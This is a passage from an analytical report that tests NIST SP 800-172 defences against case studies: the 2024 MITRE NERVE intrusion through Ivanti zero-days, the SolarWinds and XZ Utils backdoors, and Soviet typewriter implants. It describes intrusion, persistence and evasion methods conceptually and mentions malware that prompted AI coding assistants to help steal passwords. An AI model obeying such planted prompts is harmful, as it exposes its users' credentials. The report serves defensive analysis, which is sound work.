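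By NIST's definition, an advanced persistent threat adapts. If a safeguard had blocked the attackers' route, they would probably have looked for another, so a fair test of the safeguard has to consider the likely alternatives. Some uncertainty will remain because the record includes only operations that somebody discovered. The most successful operations at Tiers V and VI may still be secret, and omitting them will tend to make defences look better than they are.

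## The 2024 intrusion at MITRE: zero-days in a remote-access device

MITRE is a not-for-profit company that runs research centres for the US government. It maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' techniques, and some of its staff co-wrote the 2021 edition of SP 800-172. In April 2024, MITRE (2024) disclosed that a foreign state's hackers had broken into its Networked Experimentation, Research, and Virtualization Environment (NERVE), an unclassified network for research and prototypes. According to The Stack's *MITRE attack strikes a NERVE after Ivanti to VMware pivot*, NERVE hosted a virtual development environment for all the military branches and their weapons systems, which is close to the kind of work SP 800-172 is meant to protect. The hackers got in through zero-days, the method of Tiers III and IV.

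Nobody had certified NERVE to SP 800-172, and the Pentagon's certification scheme did not take effect until December 2024. The case can therefore show which steps of a real attack the requirements address, but not how well the requirements work.

### How the intruders got in and stayed

The attackers got in through Ivanti Connect Secure, a virtual private network (VPN) device that gives staff an encrypted connection to their organisation's network from outside. The device has to accept connections from the internet, so anyone can reach it. One flaw let an outsider skip the login check, and another let them run commands on the device. Together, the flaws let someone without a password take control of it. *Cutting Edge, Part 2*, by Lin, Wallace and colleagues (2024) at the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, traces the first use of the pair to 3 December 2023, more than five weeks before the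 flaws became public.

The dates below for events inside NERVE come from MITRE's reconstruction, as reported in SecurityWeek's *MITRE Hack* and The Hacker News' *MITRE Network Intrusion* (2024). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can order most civilian federal agencies to fix urgent security problems.

| Date | Inside NERVE | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2023 | Intruders take over a VPN device | |
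| 4 January 2024 | They log in to user accounts and study the network | |
| 5 January | They gain control of the virtual machines | |
| 7 January | They install a backdoor and a web shell | |
| 10 January | | The flaws become public; Ivanti offers a temporary mitigation |
| 11 January | They install another web shell and prepare to take data | |
| 19 January | Data leaves the network | CISA issues its first emergency directive on the devices |
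| 31 January | | Ivanti releases the first patches; CISA orders agencies to disconnect the devices |
| February to mid-March | They remain, and fail to reach other MITRE systems | |
| April | MITRE discovers the intrusion | |

A web shell is a small program hidden on a server that lets an outsider run commands through what look like ordinary web requests.

NERVE had multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. But a VPN device keeps a user's session open after login. The intruders controlled the device, so they could take over the sessions of people who had already given both proofs.

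The intruders next targeted the software layer underneath NERVE's servers. Many of those servers were virtual machines, simulated computers that share a physical host. Administrators manage them from a central console. *Infiltrating Defenses* (Crumpton and Clancy, 2024), MITRE's own technical account, describes how the intruders used an administrator's account to reach this layer and create their own virtual machines directly on the hosts. Because they bypassed the console, the new machines did not appear in its inventory. A line added to a host's startup script relaunched the hidden machines after every restart. These machines connected to both the internet and the network's internal administrative sections, which gave the intruders a route that no longer depended on the flaws in the VPN device.

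MITRE said that it had followed best practice, the vendor's instructions and the government's advice to "upgrade, replace, and harden our Ivanti system". Dark Reading's *MITRE ATT&CKED* quoted its admission that it had still missed the intruders' move into its virtual machine infrastructure. The advice was not enough because the intruders had already controlled the virtual machines for five days when the flaws became public, and work on the VPN device could not remove them from there. They also took the data out 12 days before Ivanti released its first patches. Lin and colleagues found that attackers had bypassed Ivanti's temporary mitigation to install BUSHWALK, the same kind of web shell that carried the data out of NERVE.

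MITRE did not describe the stolen data when it disclosed the attack or when it closed its investigation. If the data had been weapon designs, no later step could have undone the loss.

### The tier of the method and of the actor

The attackers got in through two zero-days in a widely used security product, which places the method of entry in Tier III or IV. They seem to have been one of the larger, better-organised teams of Tier IV, since they had written several pieces of malware for this make of device and kept adapting them as Ivanti responded.

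The number of victims is weaker evidence than it seems. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, said that a sophisticated state actor had compromised more than 1,700 organisations in January 2024. CISA was also a victim. But other attackers joined in as soon as the flaws were public, and much of their activity was automated. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Mandiant eventually counted eight groups exploiting the Ivanti flaws, five linked to Chinese espionage and three financially motivated. For three weeks in January the flaws were public and had no permanent fix, so fairly unskilled attackers could use a Tier IV discovery.

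MITRE first attributed the intrusion to an unnamed state. In May it said that the technical evidence overlapped with that of UNC5221, Mandiant's label for a suspected Chinese espionage group, and when it closed its investigation it named a "Chinese nation-state adversary". Lin and colleagues thought other groups had probably adopted some of the same tools, so the link to China is probably firmer than the link to UNC5221. The Defense Science Board put China at Tiers V and VI, but the group has shown Tier IV skills, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone tampered with Ivanti's devices before delivery.

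The group also uses simpler methods when they are enough. In March 2025 it began exploiting another Ivanti flaw, for which a patch had been available since February. Mandiant's *UNC5221 Exploits Ivanti Connect Secure Zero-Day to Deploy TRAILBLAZE and BRUSHFIRE* suggests that the group probably found the flaw by studying the patch. Attacking devices that have not been updated is a Tier II method.

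### What the requirements could have done

Very little in SP 800-172 would have kept the intruders off the VPN device. No patch existed yet for the flaws they used. The remote-access device itself enforces the rule that only known, authenticated devices may connect, and the first flaw let the intruders skip that check. A company could place two products from different makers one behind the other, so that an attacker would need zero-days in both. This would fit the requirement for diverse designs, but NIST does not specify it, and few small contractors would think of it.

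It is more useful to consider what would have happened from 31 December to 19 January, the 19 days before the intruders took the data. The three months that they remained in NERVE matter less.

Network isolation is the measure with the best evidence in its favour. The intruders checked whether they could reach a server that manages accounts on MITRE's corporate network, tried to move there and failed. MITRE's early investigation found no sign that the attack had affected its core network or its partners' systems. The public accounts do not explain exactly what blocked the attempt, but the most likely reason is that the two networks were separated. Inside NERVE, however, the intruders got from the VPN device to the virtual machines in five days. Clancy afterwards called for micro-segmentation, which divides a network into small zones with checks between them. A contractor that kept its CUI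 in a zone with its own hosts and administrator accounts would have had a much better chance of protecting it than one that drew a single boundary around the whole research network, although both could claim to have isolated their systems.

**Integrity checks.** SP 800-172 asks contractors to verify critical software with cryptographic signatures or a root of trust, a component the rest of the system can rely on because an attacker cannot easily alter it. Ivanti supplied a tool that looked for changed files on its devices. In its incident investigations, CISA (2024) found web shells on devices where the tool had reported no mismatches, and evidence that attackers had removed traces of their activity to make a device look clean. The tool's external version did detect BUSHWALK, and Mandiant credited the tool with helping to reveal a new zero-day in a later campaign by the same group, disclosed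 in January 2025. But the tool checks only the device's state at the time of the scan, so an attacker who cleans up beforehand can escape detection.

The hosts under the virtual machines offered a better opportunity. After consulting VMware, the software's maker, Crumpton and Clancy judged that secure boot, which verifies a computer's startup software, was the most effective countermeasure to the trick used to restart the hidden machines. A contractor would probably have turned it on if it had listed its hosts as critical, but might not have if it had thought only of its file servers.

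**Refresh from a known state.** Regular rebuilding can remove an implant that nobody has detected, but this case shows how easily it can miss one. In a laboratory, CISA's researchers kept full control of an Ivanti device through a factory reset and an upgrade. At MITRE, rebuilding every server in the console's inventory would have missed the hidden ones, so administrators would have had to rebuild the hosts too. They would also have had to change the passwords, since an intruder can log back in to a clean system with a stolen one. In *Supplemental Direction V1*, CISA told federal agencies to assume that attackers had compromised the accounts associated with the devices, and to reset some passwords twice. A complete weekly rebuild would have interrupted the intruders at least twice before 19 January, while a monthly one might not have happened by then. Even after a complete rebuild, they could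 have returned through the unpatched VPN device.

Threat hunters can find an intruder who uses a zero-day without knowing about the flaw. The security company Volexity discovered the Ivanti campaign in early December 2023 when it noticed suspicious movement between machines on a customer's network, which looks much the same whichever flaw let the intruder in. At MITRE, hunters could have compared the console's list of virtual machines with the list that each host was actually running, but Crumpton and Clancy published that check after the attack, when the trick was already known. It is fairer to expect that hunters would have noticed somebody unexpectedly enabling remote login on the hosts, which is unusual on any network.

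In *Another BRICKSTORM*, Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) studied intrusions since March 2025 by UNC5221 and related groups that used one of the backdoors found at MITRE. The intruders had gone undetected for 393 days on average, often longer than the victims kept the logs that might have shown how they got in. They preferred devices that cannot run ordinary security software and that many companies leave out of their inventories. Yoder and colleagues never saw them reuse a malware sample or a control address with another victim, so a search for known traces would find nothing. In one case the intruders responded to an investigation by installing a copy of the backdoor set to stay inactive for months. The average may be too high, because it comes from organisations that needed Mandiant's help and may leave out companies that caught the group early by themselves. Even so, it suggests that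 a hunting requirement could miss such intrusions if it does not name the machines to be searched.

A security operations centre would have had a public warning nine days before the theft, which is rare with a zero-day. On 10 January, its staff could have treated the VPN device as already breached, disconnected it and examined everything it had touched. CISA ordered federal agencies to do roughly this on 31 January. A contractor certified to CMMC Level 3 would have had the staff to do it. It is less clear whether they would have gone further than the vendor's advice, since MITRE followed that advice and thought it had done enough.

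On 4 January the intruders went through users' bookmarks and file shares to learn how the network was laid out. A fake share or a bookmark to a fake server could have exposed them 15 days before the data left. Clancy wanted "adversary engagement", a term that covers decoys, to become a routine part of defence. But skilled intruders can reduce their risk of being caught this way. In at least two of the later cases that Yoder and colleagues described, intruders copied whole virtual servers and read the copies without switching them on, which would not set off an alarm running on the server.

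CMMC Level 3 omits both decoys and regular rebuilding. Omitting decoys seems more serious in this case, because they could have given an early alarm and depended least on anyone suspecting a particular machine.

### Is Tier IV still rare?

The number of zero-days that attackers use each year gives some idea of how common the methods of Tiers III and IV have become. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), from Google's Threat Intelligence Group, counts 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. These counts include only flaws that somebody detected and disclosed. The yearly total has stayed between 60 and 100 for several years, with no sign of a sharp rise.

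One flaw can expose a great many networks, as the two Ivanti flaws did. Of the year's 90 flaws, 43 were in products made for businesses, a record, and 21 of those were in security and networking products such as VPN devices. Many of the flaws were basic mistakes, such as failing to check input. A contractor cannot correct these in a device it buys, and an attacker may get in through the product the contractor installed to protect its network.

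Access to zero-days has also spread. Groups linked to China used at least ten in 2025, twice as many as the year before, and they seem to share exploits that only the best-resourced groups would once have had. Criminals used nine, up from five in 2024. In one campaign, criminals had begun exploiting a flaw in Oracle's business software by August 2025, weeks before a patch was released, and they then emailed executives at many companies saying they had stolen their data.

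An attacker can also buy the capability. Exploit brokers pay the people who find vulnerabilities and resell the exploits. Commercial surveillance vendors, often called spyware companies, sell a finished service, so the customer only needs to choose whom to spy on. Charrier and colleagues named Intellexa, which obtains and uses large numbers of zero-days and sells its spyware to high-paying customers. In 2025, for the first time in their records, they attributed more zero-days to these vendors than to traditional state espionage groups. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) reported that the vendors accounted for 18 definite or likely cases out of the 42 that Google could attribute.

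These customers do not fit neatly into the six tiers. A security service that buys spyware relies on other people's tools, like a Tier I beginner, but its money lets it attack with a Tier IV method without the skill. The vendors concentrate on phones and web browsers, so their customers are more likely to attack a defence contractor through an engineer's phone than through its VPN device. The attacker may get messages and login codes from the phone even if the company never lets design files onto it, and the enhanced requirements have little effect on a personal phone outside the protected systems.

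Most attackers probably still cannot find a zero-day and turn it into a working exploit. But MITRE's own ATT&CK catalogue lists the US defence industrial base among the targets of the Ivanti campaign, so a company in that sector should treat being attacked with a zero-day, the Tier IV method, as an ordinary risk.

### How far the requirements hold at Tiers III and IV

Tier III criminals can usually choose among many victims. If a contractor keeps its CUI in an isolated zone behind the exposed product, a gang that breaks in has to do more work while a monitoring team looks for it. The requirements, even in their Level 3 version, should usually be enough then. They would do much less in a case like Oracle's, where a flaw in a business application exposes its data. The attacker may not have to move through the network at all, which leaves little for isolation to block or hunters to detect.

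The answer for Tier IV is less favourable. Before 19 January, the intruders at NERVE did several things that a company following all of SP 800-172 might have noticed, and a company that implemented it carefully would have had a fair chance of catching them in time. It is hard to claim that such a company would usually succeed, because MITRE had more expertise than almost any contractor and still took about three months to find the intruders. Later victims of the same group took more than a year on average. A company that met only Level 3 would have had a smaller chance.

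Much would depend on how the company filled in the details that NIST leaves open. If its hunting plan, its list of critical software and its rebuilding schedule all covered VPN devices and the hosts under its virtual machines, the full set of requirements could plausibly protect it against many Tier IV attacks. If they covered only laptops and file servers, the company might pass its assessment and still miss an intrusion like the one at MITRE.

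## SolarWinds and XZ Utils: vulnerabilities placed in software before delivery

In 2019 and 2020, Russian hackers put a backdoor (a hidden way in) in Orion, a commercial product that administrators use to monitor all the servers and devices on a network from one place. They inserted it while Orion's maker, the Texas company SolarWinds, was building the software, and SolarWinds then delivered it to thousands of customers as an ordinary update. The intruders at MITRE used flaws that Ivanti's programmers had left in by mistake, but the SolarWinds attackers created the vulnerability themselves, so this case tests the requirements against a Tier V method.

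### How the backdoor got into Orion

A build tool turns the source code that programmers write into the program that customers run. CNCF TAG Security, a group that catalogues attacks on software supply chains, describes how malware called SUNSPOT ran on the computer where SolarWinds built Orion and watched for the build tool to start. SUNSPOT then swapped one source file for a version containing the backdoor, and restored the original when the build finished. Programmers who checked the source code afterwards would have seen nothing wrong.

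SolarWinds then signed the result. A digital signature is a cryptographic mark showing that a file comes from the holder of a secret key and that nobody has changed it since. The first detailed public account of the campaign, FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), dates the signature on the altered component to 24 March 2020. SolarWinds signed and posted several altered updates between March and May. FireEye, a security company, named the backdoor SUNBURST and worked out what it did once a customer had installed it:

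1. It did nothing until its file was 12 to 14 days old, with the exact delay picked at random.
2. It checked that the machine belonged to an organisation's network and looked for security and forensic tools. If it found certain tools it stopped and tried again later, and it disabled some security services.
3. It looked up an internet address under a domain that the attackers controlled. The address contained the name of the victim's network in coded form, so the attackers learned who had installed the update.
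4. Depending on the reply, it either shut itself down for good or received the name of a server to contact for commands.
5. It exchanged data with that server in a form that resembled Orion's own usage reports.

The attackers could therefore infect every customer and then choose which ones to pursue.

### Whom the attackers pursued

*Understanding and Responding to the SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack*, the Senate testimony of CISA's acting director (Wales, 2021), distinguishes "exposed" organisations, which had received the backdoor, from "compromised" ones, where the attackers had used it to move into the network. SolarWinds counted nearly 18,000 exposed organisations. Investigators confirmed that nine federal agencies were compromised, and CyberScoop put the number of compromised private companies at about 100, which together make up less than 1% of the recipients.

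The attackers wanted the kind of material that SP 800-172 protects. CISA (2021) judged in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden that they were mainly after sensitive but unclassified communications, and that they also looked for chances to compromise other technology suppliers. The attackers stole thousands of officials' emails, according to techpartner.news' *SolarWinds hackers could have been waylaid by simple countermeasure*, and the clean-up was already costing hundreds of millions of dollars by mid-2021.

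In April 2021 the US government attributed the operation to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operation fits Tier V closely because a state tampered with a commercial product during development and left the weakness in place for later use. No public evidence shows that the SVR bribed an employee or entered a building, either of which would point to Tier VI.

The methods were simpler after entry. FireEye found that the group preferred to use legitimate passwords and remote access rather than malware, and removed its backdoors once it could log in as an ordinary user. In at least one case it installed a customised version of BEACON, part of a commercial product that security testers use. It then abused the systems that manage identities to read email in Microsoft's cloud. Tier II criminals can also use stolen passwords and commercial tools, but the SVR used them with unusual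 care, connecting from addresses in the victim's own country and naming its servers after the victim's machines.

Wales wanted people to think of the campaign as a sustained intrusion effort, not only a SolarWinds compromise. Some victims had lost control of their Microsoft accounts before SolarWinds shipped the backdoor, and he did not know how the attackers had got into those accounts. The Defense Science Board expected top-tier states to save their expensive methods in this way.

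FireEye discovered the operation because it was a victim. BreachExchange's *Malicious update to SolarWinds’ Orion platform blamed for global hacks, including FireEye* recounts that the company announced on 8 December 2020 that hackers had broken into its network. Five days later, FireEye named the Orion update as the route. By the company's later account, the first clue was an employee's login that used a newly registered phone the employee did not own. A routine check on a low-tier step exposed a Tier V operation about nine months after the first altered updates went out.

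### What SP 800-172 asks about suppliers

The 2021 edition has two supply chain requirements. A contractor must assess, respond to and monitor the supply chain risks of its systems, and must write a plan for managing those risks and update it at set intervals. Ross and Pillitteri list "preclude" among the effects of both requirements. CMMC Level 3 includes both, and the Pentagon wants the plan updated at least once a year.

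Neither requirement seems likely to have kept the backdoor out. SolarWinds was an established supplier with government customers, and an assessment in 2019 would probably have approved it. A thoughtful assessor might still have noticed that Orion could reach almost everything on the network and recommended restricting its access, in which case the assessment would have helped by improving another safeguard.

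In the 2025 draft of Revision 3, the new supply chain family replaced both requirements. General supply chain planning now belongs to the basic layer, SP 800-171. The draft's supply chain family has only five of the 102 requirements, though Wiley Rein thought much of the new material in the final Revision 3 concerned acquisition and supply chains. The table gives the effects that Ross and Pillitteri assigned to each of the five in the draft, and what effect each could have had on the Orion update.

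| Requirement | What it asks for | Listed effects | Bearing on the Orion update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification agreements | Suppliers agree to report compromises | Expose, limit | SolarWinds could not report what it did not know; useful from December 2020 |
| Inspection | Check chosen systems or components for tampering | Expose | Aimed mainly at equipment that has left the organisation's control |
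| Component authenticity | Detect and keep out counterfeits | Preclude, expose | None, because the update was genuine |
| Provenance | Record the origin, ownership and changes of components | Expose | Helps find affected servers quickly after a warning |
| Pedigree | Validate what critical products are made of | Expose | Could work, but only with evidence from the supplier's build |

NIST lists "preclude" only for the rule against counterfeits, and a counterfeit is a different problem from a genuine product corrupted at the source. NIST appears to accept that a buyer can seldom stop a Tier V implant from arriving.

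The pedigree requirement comes closest to addressing this kind of attack. If someone had built Orion from the same source code on an independent computer and compared the result with SolarWinds' version, they would have found the extra code. SolarWinds later began building its software in separate environments and comparing the results. A contractor can ask for such evidence but cannot normally produce it, because the source code of a commercial product is secret. The draft also leaves blank the safeguards and analysis that the requirement involves. Unless the agency filled them in strictly, a small company could satisfy the requirement with a list of components from the supplier, and a list compiled from SolarWinds' source code would not have included the backdoor.

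### Checks before installation

The altered update had a genuine signature, so it passed the signature check that SP 800-172 calls for. The customers who installed updates promptly, as good defence against Tiers I and II requires, were the ones who received the backdoor.

A contractor that tried the update on a test machine for a week before putting it into service would have missed the malicious code, which stayed inactive for 12 to 14 days. A longer trial would still have needed someone to recognise the traffic as unusual. A requirement to verify the correctness of critical software looks more promising, but SolarWinds' own programmers, who were in the best position to do this, were working from clean source code.

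Rebuilding from a trusted state fails here because the trusted copy of Orion contained the backdoor, the same problem the Defense Science Board described with gold copies. Frequent rebuilding might have helped by accident, because the backdoor checked the age of its file and did not run before the twelfth day. If reinstalling Orion reset the file's date, a server on which staff reinstalled it every week might never have reached that day. Restoring a disk image that kept the old date would have brought back a working backdoor.

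Using diverse components would have helped in principle. Ross and Pillitteri mention that this protects against failures caused by supply chain attacks, but concede that smaller organisations may find it impractical. Few companies would pay for two network monitoring products. Buying security tools from several suppliers, as the Revision 3 draft suggests, would probably not have caught the backdoor, because commercial tools of every kind missed it. However, some of those tools were on the backdoor's list of programs to avoid, so they may have kept it inactive without anyone knowing.

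### Blocking the way out

Wyden asked CISA whether agencies could have neutralised the malware by using a simple firewall rule to block outgoing connections from their Orion servers to the internet. CISA agreed that this "would have neutralized the malware", and said it had seen networks configured this way block the connection attempts and suffer no further exploitation. SolarWinds' chief executive had told Wyden's office that Orion servers had no need to connect to unknown servers on the internet.

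CISA did not say how many such networks it saw. The attackers pursued so few recipients that a handful of well-configured networks would probably have escaped anyway, so their escape is weak evidence by itself. The backdoor's design is much better evidence, because the backdoor had to connect to an outside server before it could receive commands, and the rule blocked that connection whether or not anyone knew about the backdoor.

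SP 800-171 already requires contractors to deny network traffic by default, in both directions, and allow only exceptions, so default blocking is not one of the enhanced requirements. The safeguard with the best record against this Tier V operation therefore belongs to the basic layer, which NIST says it did not design for advanced persistent threats. Every contractor at CMMC Level 2 or above should have it. But many organisations write broad exceptions for outgoing traffic because narrow ones break things, and CISA conceded that blocking everything may not be feasible for some agencies.

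CISA also warned that the measure does not apply to all types of intrusion. Web browsers, cloud services and VPN devices must connect to outside machines to work. An attacker who expected strict firewalls would look for a route that customers have to leave open. The SVR had already broken into SolarWinds. If it had managed to relay commands through the company's website, a customer that let Orion contact that site would have let the commands through.

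Isolation is the enhanced requirement that comes closest to addressing this attack. It could have kept intruders on the Orion server away from design files, but a monitoring product weakens isolation because it connects to every part of the network it watches. Ross and Pillitteri point out that even administrative traffic between separate zones counts as remote access. A contractor that isolated its CUI but let a company-wide Orion server monitor the zone would have given intruders a path into it. A contractor whose CUI zone had its own monitoring server, with no internet access and separate administrator accounts, would have been fairly safe. Isolating an internal network would not have protected CUI in email, though, because the attackers read the email in Microsoft's cloud.

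### What hunters could have seen

CISA knew of no government agency or private company whose technology for spotting unusual network behaviour would have detected or prevented the SolarWinds incident. CISA's own tools, which included machine learning applied to network traffic, also missed it. Sharing threat indicators, which SP 800-172 also requires, did not help until FireEye and others had published some. Then it helped a great deal, and CISA quickly used its records of network traffic to find agencies that might be compromised.

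Human hunters did slightly better. Wired reported in 2023 that the Justice Department had noticed odd traffic from a trial Orion server in the spring of 2020 and called in outside experts, including SolarWinds, who did not find the cause. Without an explanation, the traffic revealed very little about the attack. The department had roughly the capability that SP 800-172 asks for, and more expert help than a small contractor could get.

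FireEye nevertheless thought that persistent defence could detect the campaign, and listed signs to look for. A single computer that logs in to many others under many different accounts is unusual on most networks. So is an account that logs in from two distant places within an hour, or a scheduled task that somebody alters and then restores. A good hunting team could have looked for these signs in 2020 without knowing about Orion. But FireEye drew up the list afterwards, and only a few organisations had noticed anything before December. Hunting gave a contractor some chance, though probably not a good one, of finding the SVR before it took the contractor's files.

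### XZ Utils

The SolarWinds backdoor contacted its operators' servers for instructions, while the backdoor found in XZ Utils in 2024 waited for its operators to connect. XZ Utils is a set of free data compression programs included in nearly every version of the Linux operating system. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it in his spare time. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began to send him useful improvements. During 2022 other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained about the slow pace and pressed Collin to share control. He did, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

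In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version of XZ Utils with a backdoor. The harmful code was hidden in files that looked like test data. A script that unpacked it was in the downloadable release but not in the public source code that other programmers would read. On some Linux systems the code attached itself to the program that handles remote logins. Anyone who held the attacker's secret key could have run commands on those systems without an account.

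Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, was measuring the speed of a database in March when he noticed that remote logins were using too much computing power and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems, including Debian and Fedora, but not the stable versions that most organisations run. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, although many researchers suspect a state because of the patience the operation required.

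If the backdoor had spread, blocking outgoing traffic would not have stopped it, because it waited for a connection from outside. Login rules would not have helped either, because the harmful code ran before the login was complete. A server that accepted remote logins only from inside an isolated zone would have been much safer. The draft's pedigree requirement could also have worked here, though not for Orion, because the source code and the release were both public and anyone could compare them. Apparently no one, including the organisations that package Linux for others, did so in the five weeks before Freund's discovery.

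No requirement in SP 800-172 would have led a contractor to do what Freund did. He was not hunting for intruders, and a half-second delay would not have set off an alarm in an ordinary security operations centre.

### Whether Tier V still takes billions

The Defense Science Board estimated that creating vulnerabilities takes billions of dollars and years of work, and it hoped to raise the cost to adversaries who try to introduce them. The time estimate still seems about right. The SVR's SolarWinds campaign began by September 2019 and ran for more than a year, and Jia Tan spent over two years earning trust in the XZ Utils project.

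The Defense Science Board's figure of billions of dollars looks much too high for software. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told senators in 2021 that at least 1,000 skilled engineers had probably worked on the SolarWinds operation, a guess that other experts thought too high. Even 1,000 engineers paid $200,000 each for a year would cost $200 million. The XZ Utils operation may have needed only a few people working part-time for two years, and a few million dollars would be a generous estimate of their salaries.

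Two good arguments support the Board's position. The XZ attempt failed, so its cost does not show what a successful attack would cost. XZ Utils was also an unpaid volunteer's project, whereas the Board's definition covers commercial products and hardware. An attacker could not become a trusted engineer at a chip factory by sending in helpful suggestions under a false name.

The failure of the XZ Utils backdoor offers limited reassurance, because it depended on one engineer's curiosity about a small delay, and similar attempts that succeeded would not be public. Commercial and free software are also less distinct than they once were, since commercial products contain a great deal of free software. If the backdoor had lasted a little longer, it would have entered Linux versions that companies sell.

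Poorer states have corrupted commercial software too. In 2023 North Korean hackers put malware into signed copies of 3CX's desktop telephone program. They had got into 3CX through an employee who installed another program they had tampered with. The Defense Science Board had not named North Korea among the states at Tiers V and VI.

More recent attackers have spent even less. Many programmers assemble software from small free packages, and an attacker who steals the password or access token of one package's owner can publish a harmful version. In August 2025 attackers did this to Nx, a popular build tool. Their malware searched programmers' computers for passwords and prompted any AI coding assistants it found there to help. In March 2026 hackers whom Google linked to North Korea used a hijacked account to publish harmful versions of Axios, which a very large number of web programs use.

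These attacks technically create a vulnerability in a product before delivery, but other people noticed and removed the harmful versions within hours, whereas SUNBURST lasted about nine months. Most of the money goes into staying hidden in a widely used product, which takes skill, patience and testing. AI could reduce some of this cost, for example by letting one person run many personas like Jia Tan at once, each making helpful contributions. AI played only a small part in the Nx case, because the attackers had already got in before the AI assistants did anything.

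Operating at Tier V therefore no longer requires great wealth when the target is software, especially free software. A well-organised Tier IV group can probably operate at that level, at least occasionally. Wealth still matters for hardware and for running many long operations at once, which the Board associated with Tier VI.

### Can the requirements withstand Tier V?

SP 800-172 would not usually stop an attack that uses a Tier V method, or detect it before the protected information is lost. Both backdoors would have passed its pre-installation checks, and its detection provisions did badly against SUNBURST, even in organisations with far more expertise than a typical contractor.

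A contractor can still defend itself against a software implant, which must be able to reach its controller, or be reached by it, before it can steal anything. If the design files sit in a zone with no direct internet connection and with separate administrator accounts and management tools, most software implants cannot send them out. A company that adopted this arrangement for ordinary reasons would have been protected against both SUNBURST and the XZ backdoor without knowing about either. The isolation requirement and the basic rule on denying traffic permit this arrangement but do not require it. A company can also meet them with a zone that shares its monitoring server, update service and email with the rest of the business, and such a company would have been safe only if the SVR was not interested in it.

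The difference between the full publication and CMMC Level 3 is smaller here than it was at Tier IV. Level 3 leaves out diversity and regular rebuilding, which would have done little against either backdoor, and decoys, which might have exposed the SVR once it began to explore a network with stolen passwords. Most of the protection comes from isolation and rules on outgoing traffic. Level 3 already requires both in some form, so the protection depends mostly on how strictly a company applies them.

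## Soviet implants in embassy typewriters, and recruited insiders

The backdoors in Orion and XZ Utils depended on the victim's own network, so a company could have blocked them by isolating its design files. From 1976, Soviet intelligence hid implants with their own radio transmitters in American embassy typewriters, which required physical access to the machines. The Defense Science Board used this operation, which the US government investigated as Project GUNMAN, as its example of Tier VI. The tier also includes recruiting insiders, as Saudi officials later did at Twitter. Neither victim was a contractor holding CUI, but both cases show the kinds of attack SP 800-172 would have to address at this level.

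### Project GUNMAN

Maneki, a National Security Agency (NSA) historian, based *Learning from the Enemy* (2012) on the agency's records and interviews with people who took part in the events. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen IBM Selectric typewriters containing Soviet implants reached the US embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad. Soviet intelligence most likely installed the implants while customs officials had the typewriters, and a skilled technician would have needed about half an hour per machine. Investigators found no sign that an American had helped.

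A Selectric prints with a round ball that carries all the characters. Small metal arms turn and tilt the ball, and each character requires its own combination of arm movements. The Soviets replaced six of the arms with copies that had a strong magnet in the tip. They also replaced a metal support bar with one that looked identical but contained a sensor, circuits and a transmitter. The implant then worked as follows:

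1. When a typist pressed a key, the arms moved and disturbed the magnetic field around the bar.
2. The sensor picked up the disturbance and turned it into a digital signal.
3. The circuits compressed the signal into four bits and stored up to eight characters.
4. When the store was full, the transmitter sent the contents to a nearby listening post in a short burst of radio.

Four bits have only 16 possible values, so several characters must have shared each value. The implant also missed spaces and hyphens because the ball did not move for them. NSA analysts used probability to work out how the Soviets had probably recovered the text. Maneki still considered the typewriters a lucrative source because they gave the Soviets documents before anyone had encrypted them.

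The implants were hard to detect. Their bursts were very short and used the same band as local television stations, and the Soviets could switch them off remotely when inspectors came. In 1978, inspectors found an antenna in the embassy chimney that nobody could explain. A technician examined typewriters that year but X-rayed only the motor and parts of the power supply, because he assumed any modification would be there. The implants then ran on batteries, so he missed them. According to the Defense Science Board, the Soviets had hidden microphones in American buildings for so long that the Americans assumed they used nothing else.

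In August 1983, NSA learned that an allied government had found a sophisticated Soviet implant in its own embassy's equipment. The device and the type of machine were different from those in the American case, but NSA reasoned that the United States would be a higher priority for the Soviets. Four more typewriters with implants arrived at the U.S. embassy in Moscow in January 1984, five months after the tip. In February, President Reagan approved a plan to replace the embassy's electronic equipment and examine the old machines in the United States. NSA sent in about ten tons of equipment, and the ambassador told his staff it was an upgrade.

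About 25 people searched the returned equipment six days a week and compared X-rays of each item with those of clean ones. Many expected to find an implant in the cipher machines, which they checked before the typewriters. On 23 July 1984, a technician noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch and decided to X-ray the whole machine. The next morning his colleagues argued over whether the extra circuits he had found were an implant or memory that IBM had installed. He later said he had found the implant by luck.

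### Replacing a chip instead of a bar

The Defense Science Board describes a modern version of GUNMAN in which an attacker puts a false die, the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits, inside a genuine chip's package. An X-ray could reveal the typewriter implant because a support bar should not contain circuits, but a false die is much harder to spot because a chip is supposed to contain a die. The attacker could trigger the false die through an ordinary software update.

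The Defense Science Board's *Task Force on Cyber Supply Chain* (2017) examined this kind of attack in more detail. An attacker has to gather information on the target and its suppliers, build a malicious part, get it into the supply chain, and activate it. If the attacker does this well, nobody can detect the part until it activates, and even then the result may look like a design flaw. The task force had seen incidents that might have been failed attacks on critical weapons, but could not tell whether such attacks were widespread.

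The task force also explained the limits of the usual defences. A tamper-proof case protects a chip from someone who handles it after manufacture, but not from an attacker who changed the design or the silicon at the factory. Testers can try only a small share of the possible inputs. A supplier's reputation is the weakest basis for trust, because it depends on neither the part itself nor how it was made. For the most complex parts, the Pentagon mostly has to rely on reputation, backed by sampling and tests.

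One stronger defence uses several independent copies of a system that vote on the result. To tolerate *t* corrupted copies, a designer needs 2*t* + 1 copies. With three copies, an attacker has to corrupt two by different routes, which doubles the attacker's work but more than triples the owner's cost. Voting suits a weapon that has to function correctly, but it does little to protect secret documents, because every copy receives the same inputs and one corrupted copy is enough to leak them.

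The task force found that owning a trusted chip factory would cost the Pentagon too much. It also found that the department bought less than 1% of the world's custom-designed chips. That gives the department little influence over chip makers, and a contractor has even less.

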